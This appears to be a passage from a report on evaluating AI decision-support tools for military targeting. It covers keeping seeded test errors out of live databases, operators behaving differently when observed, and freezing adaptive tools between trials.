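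Seeded errors must stay out of live databases as well as weapon systems, so they are safest in exercises. If a force plants them in service, it should put them in a separate training queue, alongside copies of ordinary cases from the previous week. Deleting a false nomination from a live database afterwards isn't enough, because somebody may already have copied it into an intelligence report or used it to retrain the tool. Planting false items among live nominations is also dangerous even if supervisors remove every one in time, because an officer who sees a real nomination of a school might assume that it is a test and that somebody will stop the strike.

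People also behave differently when they know somebody is watching. At MASH, the operators' task was to criticise the tools, with the developers sitting behind them. This probably made them look for faults more actively than they would on an ordinary night shift. Evaluators can estimate the effect by comparing logs from tests with logs from ordinary work. If operators spend four minutes on each test case and two on each ordinary one, the test shows what they can do, and their everyday performance is probably worse. Longer trials and tests on unannounced dates would reduce the difference. Staff should know in advance that such tests take place and that the results will not go into their personal files.

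Even a good result will go out of date, because the tool will change. Stadelmann and colleagues propose "co-learning labs", in which a team and its AI system train together in simulated operations while sensors record where each is reliable. This is a research proposal and has no results yet. Such a lab could supply realistic cases and detailed records, but a tool that keeps adapting to its team would differ from the one that was tested. Evaluators would have to freeze a version for each trial and repeat at least a short test after every major update.
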